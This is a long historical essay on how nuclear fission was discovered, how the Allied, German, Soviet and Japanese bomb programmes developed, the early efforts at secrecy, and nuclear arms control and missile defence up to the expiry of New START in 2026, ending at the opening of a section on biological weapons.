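Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained fission by picturing the uranium nucleus as a drop of liquid. Something like surface tension holds the nucleus together, while electrical repulsion between its protons pushes it apart. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, reports their estimate that the two effects would cancel out in a nucleus with about 100 protons. Uranium has 92, which is close to that limit, so a neutron that enters the nucleus can make it wobble, stretch and break in two.

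The pieces fly apart with great energy. They also release two or three neutrons, because heavy nuclei contain a larger share of neutrons than medium-sized ones do. Each of these neutrons may split another nucleus.

Let k be the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is 1, it runs steadily, as in a power station. If k is 2, the number of fissions doubles in each round, and after 80 doublings the total is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

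Natural uranium does not behave this way, because more than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which splits easily. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, worked out this difference in February 1939. Slow neutrons are the most likely to split uranium-235, so a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, to slow neutrons down. A bomb needs fast neutrons, because with slow ones the uranium would heat up and blow itself apart before much of it had split. It also needs highly concentrated uranium-235, which is extremely hard to separate from uranium-238 because the two are chemically identical and differ in weight by little more than 1 per cent.

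Using plutonium avoids the need to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium within days. Plutonium fissions about as readily as uranium-235, and chemists can separate it from uranium because it is a different element. Making enough of it for a bomb takes a large reactor. A government that wanted a bomb therefore had to build either huge isotope separation plants or both reactors and chemical works.

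### From Berlin to the British report

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their result on 6 January 1939, warning that "a series of strange coincidences" might have misled them. A week later Frisch detected the fission fragments directly. Bohr and Enrico Fermi announced the news at a conference in Washington on 26 January, and several American laboratories confirmed it within days.

Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, describe how news of fission reached Berkeley. The physicist Luis Alvarez read about it in a newspaper while having his hair cut, and rushed out to tell his student. Robert Oppenheimer at first claimed to prove that fission was impossible. When he saw the electrical pulses from the fragments, he suggested within minutes that neutrons should come out too, and was soon talking about bombs.

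Whether a chain reaction could work depended on how many neutrons each fission released. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published papers on this in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April 1939. The second paper reported 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either would be enough. It was still unclear how much uranium a bomb would take. In May, Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, put the mass needed for a chain reaction at 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a shell that reflected neutrons back.

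In February 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, estimated that a fast-neutron chain reaction in nearly pure uranium-235 would need only a pound or two of the material. They sent the result to the British government in a secret memorandum instead of publishing it in a journal. Their estimate was too low, but it reduced the amount of material thought necessary for a bomb from tons to a quantity that a factory might conceivably produce.

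The government set up a scientific committee, later code-named MAUD, which first met on 10 April 1940 and approved its final report on 15 July 1941. The committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. According to Ord, the Hiroshima bomb used five or six times as much uranium and was about four times as powerful. The committee's cost estimate was much less accurate. It expected a plant that could supply ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times that.

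| Step | Date | Months after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn and Strassmann identify barium | December 1938 | 0 |
| Frisch detects the fragments | 13 January 1939 | 1 |
| Second French paper on neutrons | 22 April 1939 | 4 |
| First meeting of the US Uranium Committee | 21 October 1939 | 10 |
| Frisch–Peierls memorandum | February 1940 | 14 |
| Berkeley chemists identify plutonium | February 1941 | 26 |
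| Final MAUD report | 15 July 1941 | 31 |
| Top priority in the United States | September 1942 | 45 |
| First working reactor, in Chicago | 2 December 1942 | 47 |
| First bomb test | 16 July 1945 | 79 |

### What physicists expected in 1939

American newspaper readers could have known in 1939 that a fission bomb was conceivable. At a meeting of the American Physical Society that April, Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for many miles around a laboratory. One newspaper reported in a headline that physicists were debating whether their experiments would blow up two miles of the landscape.

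Badash and colleagues found that this talk was rarely detailed. A weapon seemed so distant to nuclear physicists in 1939 that they expected the next generation to make it. On 16 April Bohr discussed the question with several colleagues at Princeton and decided that nobody could separate enough uranium-235. "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb," he said. In June Peierls hesitated to publish a paper on how to calculate the necessary mass of uranium, but he went ahead because he thought it very unlikely that anyone could separate useful quantities of uranium-235. Eight months later, he and Frisch showed how little a bomb might need.

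Government advisers were also doubtful. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought that a bomb could not be made. Frederick Lindemann urged Winston Churchill to tell the Air Secretary the same. Even Leo Szilard, the most worried of the physicists, wrote in March 1939 that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aircraft and would have to be carried by boat.

Nobody polled physicists at the time, so historians have based their view that physicists saw a bomb as a job for the next generation on letters, notebooks and later recollections, most of them American. These sources also show that some people took the prospect seriously from the start. John Dunning, a physicist at Columbia University in New York, wrote "Here is real atomic energy!" in his notebook on 25 January 1939, and two days later recorded that his group had agreed to keep quiet about it.

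Bohr was right that separating uranium would take an industrial effort on a national scale, but he overestimated how much of a country's resources it would need. In 1944, the peak year, the American project cost about 0.4 per cent of national income. Physicists had mainly misjudged how much uranium a bomb needed and how much a government at war would spend.

### Three years of small sums, three of large ones

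Ord divides the six and a half years into about half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. The first period actually lasted nine or ten months, since it ended in October 1939, when President Franklin Roosevelt received a letter that Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed.

Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting the physicists asked for $6,000, which arrived the following March. In July 1940 Briggs requested $140,000 for further work. Vannevar Bush, who had just taken charge of American defence research, approved $40,000, and the contract followed in November. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Early Atomic Science* (2014), Bush was sceptical of the "wild notions" of atomic bombs.

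In March 1941 the British sent Briggs a memorandum explaining why fast neutrons mattered for a bomb, and he locked it up without showing it to anyone. Ord says the document was the MAUD report itself. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States in August to find out why nobody had replied. He went directly to leading physicists, including Ernest Lawrence, inventor of the cyclotron, who took up the cause in Washington. Bush had known the contents of the MAUD report since July but waited for the official copy, which arrived on 3 October. He took it to Roosevelt six days later.

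Another eleven months passed before the programme had a strong leader and priority for materials. In September 1942 the army put Leslie Groves in charge. He was an engineer officer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon. Within two days of learning of his appointment, he had bought 1,250 tons of uranium ore and chosen 52,000 acres in Tennessee for the plants. The programme had spent about $15 million in its first three years. In the three years from that September to the end of August 1945, it spent about $1.8 billion, over a hundred times as much.

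According to Ord's breakdown, about two thirds of the money paid for construction and one third for running what the project had built. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee took 60 per cent of the total, and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State took 20 per cent. Research and development took 4 per cent, and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos another 4 per cent. The project's workforce peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans. Turnover was high, and about half a million people worked on the project at some point.

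These shares understate the importance of science, because physicists cost little to hire but were hard to find. Groves could order more buildings, but no country could have trained many more physicists in six years, least of all ones as able as Fermi.

Still, production determined the pace after September 1942. The uranium bomb shows this most clearly, because its design was comparatively easy. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought six good physicists could settle most of the details of a bomb in six months. He was too optimistic about the plutonium bomb, which turned out to need a much more difficult design. But the uranium bomb was not ready until the summer of 1945 either, because the plants produced uranium-235 so slowly. At the end of the war they needed two months to make enough for one bomb.

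Groves accepted enormous waste to save time. The project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once, in case some failed, and in November 1942 its leaders decided to go from the laboratory to full-size factories without building pilot plants. The official cost estimate rose from $85 million in June 1942 to $400 million in December, and the final cost was more than four times the December estimate. Badash and colleagues remark that history might have been different if anyone had predicted a cost of two billion dollars at the start.

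Before September 1942, the American government's hesitation was the main cause of delay. Some of the work in that period would have taken time regardless of funding. For example, Fermi's team built a series of test assemblies of uranium and graphite to see how close they could bring k to 1. The projected value rose from 0.83 in September 1941 to 0.995 in April 1942 and 1.04 in August, as the materials became purer and the layout improved. But this research could have started earlier and run alongside construction, as much of it later did. If the government had acted on the British findings in July 1941, it could have given the project top priority about a year sooner.

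### Five programmes, one bomb

The five major powers had access to the same published physics in 1939, so Ord treats their programmes as a natural experiment. The comparison suggests that much depended on individual measurements and on who could correct them.

| Programme | Government support | Main mistakes | Main shortages |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | minor until September 1942, then very large | neglected fast neutrons until 1941 | top scientists |
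| Britain | moderate from 1940 | undervalued graphite | industrial capacity in wartime |
| Germany | moderate from 1939, cut back in 1942 | undervalued graphite, poor reactor layouts | heavy water, top scientists |
| Soviet Union | official from 1939, low priority from 1941 to 1943 | considered only one reactor layout | uranium, heavy water |
| Japan | moderate from 1941, about 100 researchers | none identified by Ord | uranium |

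British and German physicists both measured how well graphite slowed neutrons and gave up on it after discouraging results, perhaps because their samples were impure. The Americans later told the British about the error, but the Germans never found out. They turned to heavy water instead, and its only large source was a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. German physicists also arranged their uranium in layers for most of the war. Szilard had thought of a more efficient arrangement, a three-dimensional lattice, in July 1939, but the Germans didn't try one until February 1945. It brought them very close to a chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

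Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly, but they considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator, which cannot sustain a chain reaction with natural uranium, so they concluded that they would have to separate the uranium isotopes first. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium, and the Soviet team realized almost at once that the uranium should be arranged in a lattice. But it had only a couple of tonnes of uranium by then, and a graphite reactor needed about 50.

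Historians disagree about whether the American programme understood that a bomb needed fast neutrons. Ord writes that it did not realise a slow-neutron bomb would fizzle, and that it ignored fast neutrons for two years until the British explained the problem. Sublette (1997), in *Chronology For The Origin Of Atomic Weapons*, argues that every physicist who thought seriously about a bomb knew from the start that it needed fast neutrons, but that nobody had a plausible way to build one. Szilard's letter of March 1939 supports Sublette, because it refers to a "fast neutron bomb". But in April 1940 Briggs decided to postpone fast-neutron research until small laboratory experiments were finished. Some individuals evidently understood the need for fast neutrons, but the committee in charge did not act on it.

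Germany's capacity to build a bomb is harder to judge. Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb, so it could pay for a very large project. In April 1942 its physicists showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the programme, realised after the war that this result could have justified a much bigger effort, but nobody had made that case, and the programme lost priority. Ord thinks the most likely obstacle was a lack of exceptional scientists. Half the German nuclear physicists whose work appeared in the literature before 1933 had emigrated, and many of them were helping the Allies.

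These programmes make a flawed experiment because they were not independent and the war affected them very differently. Britain gave its findings to the United States, and Soviet spies stole findings from both. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and British factories were short of labour and within range of bombers, while American factories were safe. France dropped out after Germany invaded it in 1940. According to the Physics History Network's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, Joliot-Curie's group had led the world in chain-reaction experiments until the invasion, when two of its members escaped to Britain with the group's heavy water.

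Every well-documented programme made at least one serious technical error, including the one that succeeded. The Americans, the British and the Soviets corrected theirs with information from abroad. The Germans had no such help and did not repeat their graphite measurement.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard wanted to keep news of the chain reaction from Germany. Around 1 February 1939 he asked Fermi, who had emigrated to New York, to hold back his results, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely result and Szilard by assuming that it was true and taking precautions.

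In March, measurements at Columbia showed that fission did release neutrons. Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Edward Teller argued against publication, and Fermi agreed to follow the majority. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* to establish the date of their work, but asked the journal to delay printing them. Szilard also won over the journal's editor, as well as Bohr and several physicists in Britain.

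Joliot-Curie's group refused to withhold its results and published them, and the Americans then gave up their own ban. The plan had needed every laboratory able to make the measurement to agree, in peacetime and without government backing. The French would also have risked losing credit for their own discovery.

Governments reacted to the second French paper within a week. On 24 April two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. On the 26th a British minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to secure Belgium's uranium. On the 29th the German education ministry held a secret conference on fission. The French clearly set off these events by publishing, but withholding their results would probably have delayed them by only months, because Columbia had independently made the same measurement and other laboratories were working on the question.

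Self-censorship began to work in the United States in mid-1940. The war had changed physicists' minds, the group in Paris had broken up, and people now knew whom to ask. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper suggesting that element 94, later named plutonium, could serve as an explosive. Turner delayed publication at Szilard's request. Szilard also persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite worked well as a moderator. The government later made such restrictions systematic.

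The evidence is mixed on whether the silence about graphite stopped the German reactor. Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed it. They might have missed Fermi's paper too if it had been published. Turner's silence made no difference to Germany, whose physicists worked out the plutonium route themselves in July 1940. The censorship was also incomplete. Two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the step before plutonium, in June 1940, and Britain protested through its embassy.

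Secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed in 1940 that well-known names had stopped appearing in the journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. Secrecy did little to stop spies, who by common estimates sped up the Soviet bomb, first tested in 1949, by one to two years.

### If physicists had recognised fission in 1934

Fermi's team in Rome split uranium in 1934 and nearly noticed that they had. According to Pearson, they placed irradiated uranium in an ionisation chamber, the kind of instrument Frisch later used to detect fission. They had wrapped the sample in thin aluminium foil to block the uranium's natural radiation, and the foil also stopped the fission fragments. Other groups apparently saw the large pulses and blamed faulty electronics. In 1936 Strassmann thought he had found barium in irradiated uranium, and Meitner told him to throw the result away.

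The accepted theory had misled all of them. It implied that a neutron could knock only a small piece out of a nucleus, and that the chance of a uranium nucleus splitting in half was too small to consider. In 1936 Bohr proposed a better model, in which the whole nucleus shares the neutron's energy. But the experiment was no harder in 1935 than in 1939, and two members of Fermi's team later said that someone could have discovered fission by 1935.

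If someone had recognised fission in May 1934 and physicists had then moved as fast as they did after 1938, an estimate like that of Frisch and Peierls would have followed in about July 1935. A government that immediately committed to building a bomb, and took the same 34 months as the United States did from September 1942, would have had one in the spring of 1938.

That is the earliest plausible date, but it is unlikely. In October 1935 the British War Office refused Szilard's chain-reaction patents, although he offered them for free. Four years later, with fission known and Europe at war, the American government offered physicists $6,000. Germany was rearming and might have moved faster, since its army took up tabun within months of learning about it. But tabun required far less money and labour than a bomb. If the United States had waited to start its bomb project until it entered the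 war in December 1941, the same 34 months would have led to a bomb in October 1944, only nine months before the actual test.

These dates are rough, because they assume that an earlier programme would have known as much at the start as Groves's did in 1942. Both sides might have had nuclear weapons during the war, or fear of the bomb might have prevented the war or led each side to attack the other's nuclear plants early. Pearson does not try to choose among these possibilities.

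If scientists had recognised fission in 1934 but the United States had still waited for war before spending on a large scale, that spending would have begun only nine months sooner, and the uptake lag would have been more than ten years instead of 6.6.

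## Defences and controls against nuclear weapons since 1945

More than 81 years after the first nuclear test, no country has fielded a defence that could stop a large nuclear missile attack. Governments have relied on the threat of retaliation instead. The first major international limit came into force in 1963, 18 years after the test. The last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

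Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, and far fewer states have built one than governments once feared. People disagree about how much of this is due to treaties and how much to luck.

### Attempts at control before Hiroshima

In 1944 Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. According to Ord, Bohr persuaded President Roosevelt, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea without considering it.

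James Franck, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired a committee of seven scientists that reported in June 1945. They advised against a surprise attack on Japan, because the United States would lose the trust it needed to negotiate controls later. They suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. They predicted that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American lead.

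The same month, a panel that included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi looked for a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender, and reluctantly concluded there was none. On 17 July, the day after the first test, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman to offer Japan full surrender terms before using the bomb, and to consider the danger of an arms race. The petition never reached Truman. Ord writes that its main effect was to provoke Leslie Groves, who fired many of the signers.

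### The Baruch Plan

The first detailed plan for international control was the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the US State Department published in March 1946. It was named after Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. Oppenheimer supplied much of the technical thinking.

Uranium plants and reactors can be used for electricity as well as bombs, so inspectors who visited a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. The report proposed putting every dangerous step, from mining uranium to making plutonium, under an international authority and leaving only the safer uses to individual nations. Any government caught running its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its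 territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants on theirs.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the scheme to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the authority but added punishments for violators, and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months. At the end of December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and by May 1948 the commission had given up.

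Some historians blame Baruch for the plan's failure. Acheson and Lilienthal both disliked his additions, and his timetable would have left the United States as the only nuclear power while inspectors surveyed Soviet territory. The Americans also exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the negotiations. Other historians think no version could have succeeded, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and would never have let foreigners own Soviet mines. That order came before either American plan, which supports this view but doesn't prove that he would have refused every bargain. Ord thinks Bohr's earlier proposal would have given away little, since Soviet spies already had the secrets.

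The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. This was close to the forecast by Franck's committee, but only weeks earlier the CIA had called mid-1953 the most probable date. Diplomats had had about four years to agree on controls while only one country had nuclear weapons, and had negotiated for less than two of those years. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device, which used a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei and was roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955.

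### Why interception is hard

A nuclear missile fired from North Korea would reach Boston, 11,000 kilometres away, in about 40 minutes. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines this case, which is easier for the defender than an attack by Russia or China, and finds serious obstacles to defence in each phase of the flight.

The rocket's engines burn for the first three to five minutes, making it bright and easy to see. But interceptors have only about 100 to 200 seconds to reach it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, so they must already be close.

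The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. It is about a metre long and travels at more than seven kilometres per second. With no air to slow them, a foil balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path, so the attacker can release many balloons as decoys or hide the warhead inside one of them. In the last minute, the warhead falls back into the atmosphere. Air resistance strips away light decoys only about ten seconds before the explosion, and interceptors at this stage can protect only a small area.

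The defender can fire several interceptors at each target. If each has a probability p of hitting, and the misses are independent, then n interceptors stop a warhead with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.55, four interceptors give about 96 per cent. Against ten warheads, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 per cent, which leaves a one-in-three chance of losing at least one city. The real odds would probably be worse, because the misses are not independent. A decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all four, and a shared design flaw may make all four miss.

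The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, which cost about $70 million each. If it fires four at every suspicious object, it can deal with 11. A single warhead with nine convincing decoys would use up 40 interceptors. An attacker can also put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, so one more missile may require dozens more interceptors. The next American model will cost more than half a billion dollars each, including development.

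Defences against ordinary missiles can tolerate some failures. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, the defenders probably intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of the ballistic missiles that did not fail on their own, and the damage was slight. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, those that got through would have caused a catastrophe.

### American missile defence from the 1960s to Golden Dome

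Early American interceptors carried nuclear warheads because engineers could not guide them accurately enough to hit their targets. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced a system to defend cities, which President Nixon narrowed two years later to protecting missile silos. Both superpowers feared that defences would push the other to build more missiles, and in 1970 the United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads each, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defended sites, later reduced to one. The single American site, in North Dakota, operated for only a few months before Congress shut it down.

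In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which he hoped would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports missile defence, accepts in its *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) that the United States stopped far short of this goal. It still has nothing that can hit a missile while its engines are burning, and very little that could stop advanced Chinese missiles later in flight.

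The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002 to build a limited defence against states such as North Korea. To meet a presidential deadline of 2004, the Pentagon exempted the new system from its usual rule that weapons must be flight-tested before purchase. It put most of the interceptors in silos before their design had passed any interception test. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Defending America*, describes American policy since 2002 as relatively consistent and argues for going beyond a limited defence.

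From 1999 to 2024 the system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests, and the conditions were favourable:

- Only two tests used targets that imitated warheads from intercontinental missiles.
- In every successful test, the organisers chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background.
- When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor with the difference.
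- They never launched several targets at once.

The American Physical Society estimates that the United States has spent more than $400 billion on missile defence since 1957 and concludes that no system has proved effective against realistic intercontinental threats.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a far more ambitious missile shield, later named Golden Dome, to stop attacks by Russia and China as well as smaller powers. It would include interceptors in orbit, an idea the US Air Force first studied in 1961. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years and argues that outside analysts misunderstand his design.

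Orbiting interceptors account for most of the difference. They must fly low to reach a rising missile in time, and each spends most of its orbit out of range. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that engaging ten missiles launched together would take 7,800 satellites, each lasting five years, at a cost of $720 billion. That is $72 billion for each attacking missile, and an enemy could add an eleventh for a tiny fraction of that. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) adds that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. The budget office said that even at the full price the system "would not be an impenetrable shield", according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

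The Pentagon has since narrowed its first aim. In September 2026 Guetlein said that the first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to defend against a small rogue state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) calls his statement the first public account of how the Pentagon realistically plans to carry out Trump's order. The second stage, due by 2035, depends on technology that isn't ready yet.

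Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts for the space interceptors. Flight tests should start in 2027, and the Space Force could begin buying a working system in 2030 at the earliest, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*.

A shortage of money may delay this timetable. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026 (El Cronista, *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*). In November a Republican-led committee sharply cut the administration's request for another $17 billion (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's deputy director said the same week that work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

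The defence gap for nuclear weapons is therefore 81 years so far. If all the defences planned for 2028 worked, they would protect against a few missiles, which might count as a countermeasure against North Korea but not against Russia.

### Deterrence, early warning and locks

Frisch and Peierls wrote in their 1940 memorandum that no shelters would work on a large scale, and that the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". This is deterrence, and it works only if enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate. The nuclear powers have therefore put missiles in submarines, which are hard to find, and on trucks that move around. They have also built early-warning systems. American satellites can detect a launch within about a minute, which gives a president perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive.

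The United States also began fitting coded locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. A thief or a rogue officer cannot set off a locked weapon without the code.

Each of these measures has a weakness. Deterrence does not limit the damage if it fails, and it may not restrain an attacker who expects to die anyway or whom nobody can identify. Early warning makes retaliation more certain, but it also means a false alarm could start a war. A lock on a weapon cannot prevent its use if a leader gives a valid order based on bad information.

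Missile defence may also weaken deterrence. An imperfect defence is of little use against a full attack, but it might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a first strike against it. The enemy therefore has reason to build more missiles or to launch them sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) notes that some members of Congress have raised this objection in debates since the 1950s. Russia has announced weapons meant to get past American defences, including a nuclear-powered underwater drone.

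Better detection could have the same effect. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI might one day reveal the positions of submarines and mobile launchers, which would remove the concealment that retaliation depends on. This is still speculation about future systems.

### The treaties and their control gaps

| Control | Binding from | Years after the first test |
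|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act | 1 August 1946 | 1.0 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 10 October 1963 | 18.2 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 March 1970 | 24.6 |
| First US–Soviet limits on missiles | 3 October 1972 | 27.2 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 22 January 2021 | 75.5 |

The shortest control gap comes from a national law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the US government a monopoly on bomb material and made it a crime to reveal nuclear secrets. The Act restrained private companies and foreign partners but left the government free to build as many bombs as it liked. Eighteen years is the better figure for a rule that binds nuclear states.

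The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 followed years of public alarm about radioactive fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis the year before. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and reduced fallout far more than it slowed the arms race. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left these tests out of the treaty and continued them for decades.

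Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states began signing in July 1968, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons in return for this pledge and access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that these members are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

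For the first two decades of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency looked mainly at the material and sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member that had appeared to be complying with the treaty, had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

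The Prohibition Treaty of 2021 bans nuclear weapons altogether, though no state that has them has joined.

### After New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, ending more than 50 years of negotiated limits. Inspections to check compliance had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026).

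Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump did not accept, and wants a treaty that includes China, which has more than 600 warheads and could have about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), and Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France. China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller, and denies an American accusation that it has carried out secret tests, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026).

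According to the Kremlin, both sides agreed in February to start talks soon. Six months later there was still no dialogue (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 October Trump said that he was ready to discuss disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in China (An ninh Thủ đô, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026).

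The three leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that they needed to reduce nuclear risks and that nobody could win a nuclear war, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Such a statement is not binding and sets no limits.

### Did controls work, or luck?

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. In 2026 nine countries have them. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty probably did a good deal to keep the number low, because it made secret programmes riskier and gave countries some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs. But American protection also made bombs less necessary for Germany and Japan, and American pressure helped to end programmes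 in South Korea and Taiwan.

Treaties do much less to explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. None bars the nuclear powers that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty from using the weapons they kept. Deterrence is one explanation. Another is that Hiroshima and Nagasaki made later leaders reluctant to use the bomb, as Edward Teller predicted in July 1945. Most of his colleagues expected the bombings to make further use more likely.

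The case for luck rests on several documented near misses. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster.

During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Accounts of what happened on board differ. In the most dramatic, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to talk him out of it.

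In November 1979 a training scenario appeared on live American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors and found no sign of one. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more, and reported a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket engines.

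One can also read these cases as successes, since somebody or something stopped each one. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation. But designers had planned only for officers to compare sensors, as officers did in 1979, and not for Petrov to distrust a system reporting high confidence. A coded lock would not have helped in 1983 either, because any launch would have followed a valid order.

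The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the annual chance of nuclear war were 5 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be less than 2 per cent, so the true risk has probably been lower. If the annual chance were 1 per cent, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been 44 per cent. The historical record is therefore consistent with a 1 per cent annual risk, which would make a nuclear war more likely than not over the next 81 years.

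## Biological weapons, vaccines and the screening of DNA orders

Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms, or toxins that living things produce, to harm people, animals or crops. The German doctor Robert Koch showed in 1876 which bacterium causes anthrax, and farmers had a vaccine for their animals by 1881. German agents began infecting Allied horses with anthrax in 1915, 39 years after Koch's discovery and 34 years after the vaccine.

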